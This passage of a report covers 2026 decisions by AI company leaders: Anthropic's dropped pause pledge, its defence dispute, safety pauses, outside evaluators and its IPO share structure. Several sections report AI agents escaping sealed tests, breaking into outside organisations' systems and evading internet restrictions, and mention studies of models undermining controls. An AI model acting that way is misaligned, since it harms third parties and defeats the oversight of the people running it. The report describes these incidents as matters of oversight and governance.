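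Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's $13 billion round that September, and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX helped lead a $30 billion round in February 2026. No public evidence shows that either fund has influenced a decision. The memo is useful because Amodei was writing for staff, not the public, and openly weighed a principle against the company's position before choosing the latter. People who believe Anthropic makes the industry safer can defend that choice, but the same argument would justify almost any compromise that kept Anthropic among the leaders.

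### The pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy, which sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) by how dangerous they could be. The company promised to pause training or withhold a model whenever it lacked the safeguards that the model's level required. Other companies soon published similar policies.

Anthropic began to loosen the terms well before 2026. It had committed to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", so that the next set of precautions would always be ready. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, after finding that the model might help a novice make a biological weapon. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the policy by then broadly described the abilities that would count as ASL-4 but lacked the detailed warning tests Anthropic had promised. A spokesperson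 replied that the 2023 version was outdated and that the company had described the changes on its website.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while rivals raced ahead. He could argue that the world is no safer if a careful company stops and careless ones overtake it. But competitors were already racing in 2023, and the pledge had been valuable because it applied even when keeping it would hurt the company.

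The new policy relies more on disclosure, including regular reports on the risks from Anthropic's models. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, reviewed part of the first such report. METR (2026) concluded that the section on AI research and development did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR thought was too small and too loosely worded to provide much evidence about the overall risk. A company can open its reasoning to criticism in this way without losing ground to competitors, whereas a pause would have delayed Anthropic's work.

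### The dispute with the US defence department

In the same week, Anthropic made its most expensive refusal, rejecting the US defence department's demand for the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Its contract with the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was worth up to $200 million and barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, had given Anthropic until 27 February to agree. He threatened to cancel the contract and to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain, a measure normally meant for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries.

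The day before the deadline, Amodei answered that he could not "in good conscience" agree. He argued that AI systems were not yet reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person involved, and that domestic mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Hegseth applied the label and said that military contractors could not do business with Anthropic. If the courts had let him enforce that ban broadly, it could have cut the company off from Amazon and Google, which supply its computing power.

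Anthropic sued in March and told the court that it might lose billions of dollars in revenue that year. A federal judge in California soon temporarily blocked the government's measures, although an appeals court in Washington left a separate designation in force in April. Reuters reported that by the end of July Anthropic's sales were running at more than $65 billion a year, but Amodei could not have known in February that the company would do so well.

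OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the deadline. Altman said it contained protections on the same two subjects, and OpenAI later tightened the wording on surveillance. The episode comes close to a direct comparison of two leaders' characters, but it is imperfect because the department, whose quarrel with Anthropic had become personal, may have offered OpenAI terms it had refused Anthropic. Amodei also had a business reason to refuse. Many of his researchers had joined because of Anthropic's principles, and some might have left if he had abandoned those principles.

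Amodei approved all three decisions, on Gulf money, the pledge and the defence contract, within about seven months. He compromised when he thought sticking to a principle would lose Anthropic its place at the frontier, but stood firm against a government that threatened its revenue and perhaps more. Someone who knew only that he was principled, or only that he was ambitious, would have predicted some of these choices wrongly.

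### Pauses after the break-ins

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI then paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

Anthropic's Claude models had also reached the open internet from tests that were supposed to be sealed and broken into the systems of three outside organisations, in incidents going back to April. In August Anthropic halted cybersecurity tests that involved outside systems and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

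OpenAI stopped again after 20 September, when an agent in training got past internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. This time the company said it would pause most training, testing and internal use of its most capable models wherever they could operate other software, until it was confident in new safeguards. Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI therefore gave up at least some revenue from a finished model while rivals kept selling theirs.

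These pauses show that both companies could stop at short notice when they chose to, something people in the industry had often called unrealistic. They are weaker evidence of restraint, because the first pauses came only after the companies' systems had broken into other people's computers. Even a leader with little interest in safety might stop work that had become embarrassing and legally risky.

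Anthropic held back one model, Mythos, before any known harm. Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the company kept it from general release between February and June 2026. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei's own estimate that this gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He published the estimate months later while defending the company's record.

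### Amodei's call to slow down

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly. He thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thought that with the models of 2026, an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

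Two things had changed his mind. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he thought the Hugging Face attack could have happened, in some form, at any frontier company. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over computers across the internet.

Amodei proposed that each company admit independent evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that their governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He committed Anthropic only to the first, which it could do alone. Altman replied the same day that "we need to pace the frontier", as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported, and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. *The AI Industry Has Finally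 Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis also supported the proposal. But President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* called Amodei's essay an attempt to protect American dominance.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had also delayed its next model, moving the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. The company is using the time to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment, and is continuing smaller experiments. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期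 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait about 60 to 90 days. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models and that Amodei described the delays as costly.

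Tech Trenches questions how much the delay cost Anthropic. Outsiders saw neither the original release date nor the plan behind it, and Anthropic alone will decide when its safeguards are good enough. The company had also released updated models on 9 November, ten days before it listed on the stock market. Tech Trenches accepts that the delay is real, because the company's prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Investors did not treat the news as a disaster, and the shares rose 15.9% that day, although index funds were also having to buy them.

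The table sets out when each act of restraint came and how long it lasted.

| Decision in 2026 | Before or after harm | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos | Before any known harm from its release | About four months |
| Anthropic refuses the defence department's terms | Before the uses it objected to | It kept to the refusal after the government retaliated |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning | After the Hugging Face attack | Two weeks, and longer for its largest run |
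| Anthropic suspends riskier training | After its models entered three organisations' systems | Several weeks |
| OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models | After another agent evaded restrictions | No fixed end when announced |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Before release, but after earlier agents had done harm | No fixed end when reported |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | Before the model existed, but after the summer's break-ins | At least six weeks |

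### Zuckerberg and Musk

Mark Zuckerberg's main promise was openness. In July 2024 he wrote that publishing AI models for anyone to run was necessary for a good future. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. By then its latest published models had disappointed developers, and he was spending heavily to catch up. In April 2026 Meta chose not to publish its new flagship model, Muse Spark, though it published a different model, Muse Glimmer, in August.

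Zuckerberg had both commercial and safety reasons for keeping a strong model private, so this could be seen as either a retreat or a precaution. In September 2026 he suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. A company may therefore delay a particular release even if its leader rejects a general slowdown.

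Elon Musk's actions have matched his words less closely. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking every AI laboratory to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He registered his own AI company, xAI, in Nevada the same month. In July he said he would pause AI development if he could, but did not think that was realistic, so he would build an AI himself. xAI began as a public benefit corporation but had quietly given up that status by May 2024.

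Musk responded to Amodei's essay with "Dario is right". He added that research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a release would do little to reduce the danger that most worried Amodei, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing. Musk has feared AI for longer than almost any other company leader, and that fear has led him to found two of the companies competing to build it.

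### Whether the evaluators are in place

Amodei promised to give a team of outsiders lasting access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether Anthropic followed its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess its models during training. By early December 2026 Anthropic had largely done this with one organisation, and OpenAI had started something narrower.

In October, six METR employees received offices and computers at Anthropic, and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over what evaluators published, and that Anthropic had since softened its position. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, including Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, which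 already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody who does significant other business with a laboratory should evaluate it.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a limited project. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will examine misbehaviour in one large training run, and Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers understand what happens inside their models.

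| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|
| What they can see | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, data and documents for each project, but not internal Slack messages |
| Whom they can talk to | METR has interviewed staff | Apollo may speak freely only with approved staff, and can ask for others |
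| What they can publish | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public | Terms differ; Apollo can explain how redactions limit its conclusions, while Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

Critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. "Nobody has access to internal Slack," Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She added that outside researchers need to interview employees, who can point out what the researchers have missed. In many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessors' teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work and that it expects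 to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but observes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That was the main purpose of the original proposal. OpenAI had also dismissed three safety researchers in October, saying that they had mishandled sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, their former colleagues may now hesitate to speak to an assessor.

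METR, an evaluator with deep access, reported in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the gain to AI itself. The uncertainty ranged from about 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR published the finding within weeks of Anthropic's stock market listing. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow progress, so readers could not see some of the evidence on how far the acceleration might go.

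In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that one careful company can lead others to be more careful. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says that those companies nearly always take more interest afterwards. Altman's promise, made hours after Amodei's, is a good example of this effect. OpenAI's later terms show the effect's limits, because a rival can copy the popular part of a commitment and leave out the burdensome part.

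### What a three-month pause would cost

Company leaders usually defend backing away from a promise by pointing to their competitors. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the lead among frontier AI companies changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

If a company takes the lead and immediately stops all development for three months (13 weeks) while its rivals continue, in the median case a rival passes it after seven weeks and it spends the other six behind. When it resumes, it has the same model, while its rivals have had three more months of work. The effect of the pause depends on how large the company's lead was, which is different from how long the lead would have lasted.

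| Lead over a rival before the pause | Position after three months |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 months behind |
| 2 months | 1 month behind |
| 6 months | 3 months ahead |
| 12 months | 9 months ahead |

Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. By those figures, an American company that paused alone for three months would probably lose its lead over American rivals but not fall behind Chinese companies. This assumes steady progress. If development has become twice as fast, as METR estimates for Anthropic, a three-month pause now means missing as much progress as a six-month pause did a year earlier.

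A company that pauses alone also loses more time than the public gains. If it pauses for three months and its closest rival is one month behind, the rival reaches the same abilities a month later and then goes further. The public gets at most one month's delay in those abilities, along with three months without new dangers from the company that paused. If every frontier company paused together, the public would get the full three months and no company would lose its place. That is the best argument for asking governments to set the pace, and Amodei warns that some agreements between companies would need government help to be legal.

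Epoch's finding also weakens the case for never pausing. Only a handful of companies have been near the front, so 17 changes in the lead mean that some must have lost it and won it back. At least some companies that fell to second place kept their investors and customers. A company that expects to be overtaken within weeks also gives up less by pausing than one with a secure lead.

The main question is whether this pattern will continue. If AI systems take over most of the work of improving AI, a company a few months ahead might use its better model to pull further away, and a company that lost its lead might never regain it. A leader who believes this will find a pause hardest to accept at the time Amodei thinks it matters most. Anthropic's six-week delay is about half as long as the pause in the example and leaves the company's smaller experiments running, so it tests only a mild version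 of the problem.

### Whether mission structures go with better behaviour

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI and organised the 2023 letter Musk signed, grades AI companies on safety. In its December 2025 index, a panel of outside experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek a D. Alibaba received a D−. No company scored above a D on preparing for the most extreme risks. The grades predate the 2026 decisions described here.

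Anthropic and OpenAI, the only two of the eight companies with a body meant to guard a public mission, took the top two places. If structure had nothing to do with the grades, the chance of two particular companies doing so would be one in 28, or one in ten among the five Western companies alone. Neither figure is strong evidence that structure matters, because Anthropic and OpenAI also differ from the rest in other ways. Both were founded by people worried about AI, who would probably have published more about safety under any legal form. Google DeepMind, an ordinary subsidiary of a listed company, has no such body and came close behind them.

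The grading also favours companies with these structures. The institute's criteria include a company's legal structure and mandate, so a mission guardian can raise the grade even if it has never changed a decision. Companies that publish more also give the panel more to reward, but the panel can end up rewarding promises that haven't yet been kept. In July 2023, an assessor reading OpenAI's Superalignment announcement would have given the company credit for pledging a fifth of its computing power.

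The institute chooses both the criteria and the panel, and one of its founders, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round. A grader with no ties to any of the companies would be more convincing, although this does not show that the experts favoured Anthropic, and the institute has criticised every company in the index.

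## 2026: AI companies sell shares to the public under founder control

During 2026 Dario Amodei and his co-founders decided which of Anthropic's promises to keep, and in the autumn the founders became harder to remove. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. In its prospectus for investors, the company disclosed that its seven co-founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters and that the Long-Term Benefit Trust would elect most of the board. Public shareholders got part of any future profit but could not buy control of the company.

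### Five classes of shares

Anthropic has five classes of stock, which separate the right to profit from the right to vote.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, staff and other investors | One vote per share on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Google and Amazon | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
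| T | The Trust | Electing and removing the Trust's directors | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company the co-founders set up | 50.1% of the vote on general matters | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few special matters | No |

"General matters" include the election of every director whom the Trust does not choose.

Class F is a single share that always carries 50.1% of the total votes, so its number of votes grows whenever other people receive new voting shares. If Class A holders had 8 billion votes, Class F would have about 8.03 billion. If Anthropic then issued another 2 billion Class A shares, Class F would have about 10.04 billion. Each new funding round therefore reduces the voting power of early investors such as Jaan Tallinn, but not that of Founder LLC.

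Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that a majority of Founder LLC's seven members decides how it votes, so any four can control its vote. The members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and whom people often call a co-founder, is not a member.

According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, each founder can sell or give away 98% of the stock they held at the listing before losing a say in the Class F vote. The limit may be this high partly because the founders have made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their shares.

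After the offering, the seven held about 1.67 billion shares in total, including options and other stock awards. If each kept only 2% of their shares, they would together own about 33 million, worth $2.8 billion at the offering price. That is roughly 0.2% of the company's $1.5 trillion valuation, but the founders would still have 50.1% of the votes.

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also compares the arrangement to that of the New York Times, whose controlling family has long elected most of the directors while public shareholders elect a minority. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, who own no part of the company, the family owns part of the business it controls.

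### The Trust in 2026 and the board of seven

Early in 2026 the Trust lost two trustees and appointed one, which left it with three. By November it had five again, including Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve. thezvi thinks the Trust still looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

In April Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the Trust formed a majority of the board, about 17 months after the Trust became entitled to choose a majority. The board also set up a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, KSL reported.

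The trustees are not allowed to have a financial stake in Anthropic, but the directors they elect are. Reed Hastings, whom the Trust helped to appoint and who is now the lead independent director, had 9,410 shares before the listing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. They were worth about $780,000 at the offering price, a small part of his wealth as a billionaire. A charitable fund he established also expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares. He could not spend the fund's profits on himself, but he might still care how much it could give away.

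The board now has seven seats. The Trust elects three directors, and the other stockholders, in practice the founders, elect three more. The Trust also nominates the seventh, but needs the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. In a New York Times article republished by The Irish Times, Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who studies mission guardians, said that the autumn changes had "watered down" the Trust's authority but did not "fundamentally change the governance of the company".

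Comparing today's board with the one Anthropic's lawyers described in 2023 helps explain Fried's first remark. Under the 2023 plan, the Trust would eventually have elected a majority of the board, three of five directors, without needing anyone else's consent. It can now elect three of seven without consent.

The trustees probably agreed to this. Under the earlier rules, changing the Trust's powers normally required their consent unless stockholders used the supermajority override, and there is no report that they did. If the trustees did agree, the Trust's most important act of 2026 was to accept a limit on its board majority within about half a year of appointing it. They may have thought keeping the founders in control justified the limit, or they may have had little choice before a listing that the company wanted. They have not publicly explained their reasons.

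Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the Trust can elect most of the board. Controlled companies are exempt from some of the exchange's rules, including the requirement that an independent committee nominate directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and board chair, on its nominating and governance committee. The Trust exists to keep the company's managers in check, but its power to elect most of the board has allowed one of them a formal part in choosing directors.

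### A vote to dismiss the chief executive

Suppose the Trust's three directors want to dismiss Dario Amodei and the founders' three want to keep him. If all the directors attend, the vote ties and the motion to dismiss him fails.

| The seventh director | For dismissal | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sides with the Trust's three | 4 | 3 | Amodei goes |
| Sides with the founders' three | 3 | 4 | Amodei stays |
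| Has left, and the seat is empty | 3 | 3 | Amodei stays |

The one director whom both sides had to accept holds the deciding vote. That person may be more impartial than either side and could prevent a rushed dismissal like the one at OpenAI in 2023. But a committee that wants to protect Amodei can refuse anyone it thinks likely to vote against him.

The empty seat matters because trustees might remove a seventh director who sided with the founders. If the committee then rejected each new nominee, the Trust would be stuck at three votes without the committee having to win an argument about Amodei's conduct.

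If the motion passed, the founders could not use Class F to reverse it, since only the board can appoint or dismiss officers. They could fill their own three seats with new people, but they would still have only three votes. No certificate of incorporation can prevent them from resigning and inviting the staff to follow, as Altman's supporters threatened to do.

These vote counts protect Dario Amodei only while his co-founders support him. If four of them turned against him, they could direct Founder LLC's vote and replace the three directors elected by stockholders with people who would join the Trust's directors in voting to dismiss him. Daniela Amodei would probably vote with Dario, so four of the other five co-founders would have to turn against him. The seven have worked together since they left OpenAI in 2020, so a revolt is unlikely, but they also know him far better than the trustees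 do.

### A vote of all the stockholders

The founders' Class F shares give them 50.1% of the votes at a stockholders' meeting, and their Class A shares add to that. After the offering, each founder held about 3.2% of the Class A shares. Class A as a whole carries 49.9% of the votes, so each founder has about another 1.6% of the total.

| Voters | Share of the total vote |
|---|---|
| Founder LLC | 50.1% |
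| The seven founders' own shares (7 × 1.6%) | 11.2% |
| Everyone else | 38.7% |

If the founders agree, they have 61.3% of the votes and would win by more than 20 points even if every pension fund, index fund, employee and private investor voted against them.

The seven founders don't all need to agree to win a vote. If four direct the Class F vote one way and the other three vote their own shares with the public, the four have 50.1% plus 6.4%, or 56.5%, against 43.5%. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which summarises a CNBC report, relays the company's warning that the structure could make it harder for stockholders to vote out directors or for a buyer to complete a takeover the company doesn't want.

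The founders also vote some shares that they have given away. Dario Amodei holds permanent proxies for a small block of 4.6 million shares owned by donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors recommend where the money goes.

### An attempt to override the Trust

Under the certificate in force from November 2025, a combined vote of 85% was one way for stockholders to use the supermajority override. That threshold may have changed when the listing introduced new classes of shares, so the following calculations only show how the founders' holdings would affect a vote that required 85%.

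| If the threshold were 85% | Class F counts | Class F does not count |
|---|---|---|
| The founders' share of the vote | 61.3% | 22.4% |
| The most that everyone else could reach alone | 38.7% | 77.6% |
| Support the founders would need from everyone else | About 61% of their votes | About 81% of their votes |

The founders alone could block an override whether or not Class F counts, so investors could not remove the Trust while the founders supported it. The founders would also need many other voters' support to end it. If Class F counts, they would need about three-fifths of the other votes.

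Before the listing, a second route required the separate consent of the founders, the Series A investors and the later investors. Private investors usually hold preferred shares, which normally convert into common stock when a company lists. Tallinn and the other Series A investors would then lose their separate say.

thezvi, who went through the filing in detail, concludes that the founders can now overrule the Trust together with the employees. This gives Class E its importance. An employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares he or she has pledged to charity, and the class disappears when Class F does.

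Trustees may therefore now have to avoid offending the founders rather than outside investors, and the founders would need the staff's support. At OpenAI in 2023, nine-tenths of employees backed their chief executive against the board when their shares were at risk. Weighting employees' votes by how much they have pledged to charity should give more say to those with less personal wealth at stake. But employees who have pledged shares to a malaria charity still want it to sell them at a high price, and may trust the founders more than trustees they have never met.

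Fried expected the override to work mainly as a threat. If the founders and staff can now make that threat, the trustees have the least protection in a dispute with the company's own leaders, and more in a dispute with Wall Street if the founders side with them.

### Who can sue the directors

The founders cannot use their votes to stop a lawsuit. The listing also lowered the stake stockholders need to sue over how the board balances interests, from 2% of the shares to $2 million worth.

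Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at the offering price, excluding stock awards that have not yet become shares, according to 24 Chasa's *„Антропик“ набра рекордните 81,3 млрд. долара при първичното си публично предлагане*. This figure is the better one to use here because the law refers to outstanding shares. Two per cent of it is $22 billion, so the listing cut the requirement by a factor of 11,000.

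At $83 each, it takes 24,097 shares to reach $2 million, so 241 people with 100 shares each would have enough. At the first day's closing price of $97.17, 206 people would have enough. A campaign group could raise the money to buy the shares, but Delaware normally requires people who sue on a company's behalf to have owned shares when the directors made the disputed decision.

Such a suit would be hard to win. The claim belongs to the company, so its directors can usually control it unless the plaintiffs show that most of the board cannot judge the matter fairly. If the suit went ahead, judges would apply the lenient standard that protects the directors of a public benefit corporation. The plaintiffs could still hope for internal documents and publicity. A board that expects a suit may also keep better records of how it weighed a dangerous release.

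### How much Anthropic raised

News reports gave different sums for the offering because they counted different sets of shares. Anthropic set the price on 18 November for 980 million shares (Anthropic 2026). The banks managing the sale had an option to buy another 147 million, and Anthropic (2026) announced when the sale closed on 20 November that they had bought them all. Seven technology companies also bought Class N shares privately at the same price.

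| What the figure includes | Sum |
|---|---|
| A forecast made before Anthropic set the price | About $65 billion |
| The 980 million shares | $81.3 billion |
| Those shares and the banks' option | $93.5 billion |
| The 980 million shares and the private sale | $107.3 billion |
| All the shares sold | $119.5 billion |

NTV's *Anthropic'ten ilk halka arzda 1 milyar 127 milyon hisse satışı* (2026) reported from the company's statement that Anthropic's share sale totaled $119.5 billion before fees. Anthropic received about $117.6 billion, and the rest went to the founders, who each sold 3,378,378 shares for about $280 million. The public part alone was the largest stock market listing ever, ahead of the rocket company SpaceX's in June.

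The buyers in the private sale were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and a TSMC investment company. These companies make chips or rent out computing power, which Anthropic needs to train its models, and several of them will receive a good deal of its spending. Their shares carry no ordinary votes, but Anthropic's dependence on them as suppliers gives them informal leverage. The listing may have made this leverage more important, because suppliers are now among the few outsiders whose objections could immediately harm the founders.

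The new money weakens any single investor's threat to withhold the next round. But Anthropic has made long-term commitments of $900.9 billion, mostly for computing power, and about half falls due by the end of 2030. If its cash and short-term investments had stayed at their June level, the proceeds would have brought them to about $250 billion. Customers may pay much of the difference. If they do not, Anthropic will have to borrow or sell more shares, and Founder LLC's 50.1% does not give it the power to make anyone buy them.

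### What investors asked, and what critics and the company said

Anthropic's mission plainly did not keep investors away from its IPO, though some people had expected them to pay less for a company that might sacrifice profit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that public benefit corporation status could lead some investors to mark down the stock. By November, orders came to nearly seven times the number of shares on offer, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. Anthropic charged $83 a share, above its planned range of $70 to $78. An ordinary company with the same business might have fetched even more.

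Many investors may not have thought about Anthropic's governance. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at the company, told the New York Times that investment managers had called him repeatedly before the listing to learn about its business, but few asked about its governance, which he considered one of its main strengths. He believed Anthropic would choose safety over money and agreed with that priority, but thought it might put some investors off.

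Paul Abrahimzadeh, a partner at the investment firm 1789 Capital, said the layers of control could be difficult for investors to understand. He still thought their enthusiasm was inevitable, saying, "You have to own it." Many funds copy a stock index, so their managers must buy shares in a company of this size once the index includes it. They cannot demand better terms, and under founder control they have no useful vote afterwards.

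Buyers who have not thought about the mission may be surprised when it costs them money. Anthropic would have a strong legal position, since it warned them that its structure could lead to decisions that reduce the value of their shares. But if nobody read the warning, it is little help in predicting how investors will react. They might accept a delay as part of the bargain, or they might sell. A falling share price would hurt employees paid in stock and make the next fundraising more expensive.

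The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds, has long opposed arrangements that give founders more votes than their ownership would. In 2026 it wrote a letter of complaint about SpaceX. Its executive director, Glenn Davis, said the council would "wait and see" on Anthropic, but he thought the founders' voting power made them "accountable to themselves" and not to stockholders.

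Davis's objection comes from people whose job is to protect investors' returns, and a defender of the mission could answer that Anthropic wanted to avoid exactly this accountability. But the public could raise the same objection, because someone who wants the founders to be more cautious has no more votes than someone who wants them to hurry.

Anthropic defends founder control by saying that its founders have the knowledge and commitment to carry out the mission when markets would push against it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported that the company described its culture in a September draft of the filing as "low-ego" and "truth-seeking". The seven founders have also stayed together for more than five years while other AI companies lost co-founders, and the arrangement spreads power among them. This is a reasonable argument for giving control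 to seven founders instead of one, but a weaker argument that nobody outside the seven should be able to outvote them.

thezvi found the filing less reassuring about what the founders mean to do with their freedom. By his reading, Anthropic played down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to accept real costs for safety, and would slow the pace of development only if the whole industry did. Eleven days after the listing Amodei nevertheless announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model on its own. Companies write prospectuses partly to limit lawsuits and attract buyers, so they may be a poor guide to how cautious the leaders will be. The delay is also a modest one, and it came after the company had received its money.

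### Founder control at SpaceX and Meta

Two large companies that build frontier AI are precedents for Anthropic's arrangement, though neither has anything like the Trust. SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion in its June listing and left Elon Musk with dominant voting control. Mark Zuckerberg has controlled Meta since before it listed in 2012, through shares that carry ten votes each.

| Company | Who decides stockholder votes | Who else can elect directors |
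|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven founders, of whom four are enough | The Trust elects three of seven and nominates a fourth |
| SpaceX | Musk | Nobody who can outvote him |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Nobody who can outvote him |
| OpenAI, not yet listed | The OpenAI Foundation, on the choice of directors | Nobody, since the Foundation appoints them all |

At SpaceX and Meta, the leader whom the directors might have to dismiss can also replace them. Some directors will still tell him that he is wrong, but they risk losing their seats if he disagrees. Anthropic's founders cannot replace the Trust's three directors, so those three can object openly and stay on the board. This is an advantage over the other two companies, even though three votes out of seven are too few to win.

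Founder control at Meta has lasted long enough to show one of its drawbacks. For years, stockholders submitted proposals at annual meetings about the safety of children on Meta's services, and the company resisted them. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the matter. The proposals might not have prevented the harm even if they had passed, since such proposals usually ask a board to act or publish a report but do not compel it. But the stockholders who made them had noticed an expensive problem early, and Zuckerberg did not need their votes.

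A similar proposal about AI safety at Anthropic would also fail if the founders opposed it. If 80% of the votes outside the founders' control supported it, it would receive only 31% of the total (80% of 38.7%). That would look like a heavy defeat, and readers would have to exclude the founders' votes to see that most other investors were worried.

Proposals could still be useful for that reason. Stockholders can use them to question the directors in public, and if many outside investors vote for one, the Trust's directors can cite that support in the boardroom. Anthropic has not yet held an annual meeting as a listed company, so nobody knows how its founders will respond to a proposal that most other stockholders support. The founders could promise to take such a result seriously, and to have the board publish a reply, without giving up any votes.

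Founder control can also support caution. Zuckerberg could delay a Muse model over safety concerns without fear that investors would replace him, though he could equally have released it. At xAI, by contrast, Musk dropped the public benefit form within about a year of founding the company. The two leaders have very different records even though the same kind of voting power protected both, so an outsider can infer little from the form of control about how a leader will use it.

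### OpenAI's plans for a listing

OpenAI said in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted draft papers for a listing but that "it may be a while", according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. In November, Mascarenhas and Lipschultz reported that OpenAI did not plan to list before 2027.

If OpenAI sells shares to the public, the OpenAI Foundation will control the company because it appoints the directors. Neither Altman nor any other founder has an equivalent of Anthropic's Class F. Unlike Founder LLC and the Trust, the Foundation answers to two attorneys general.

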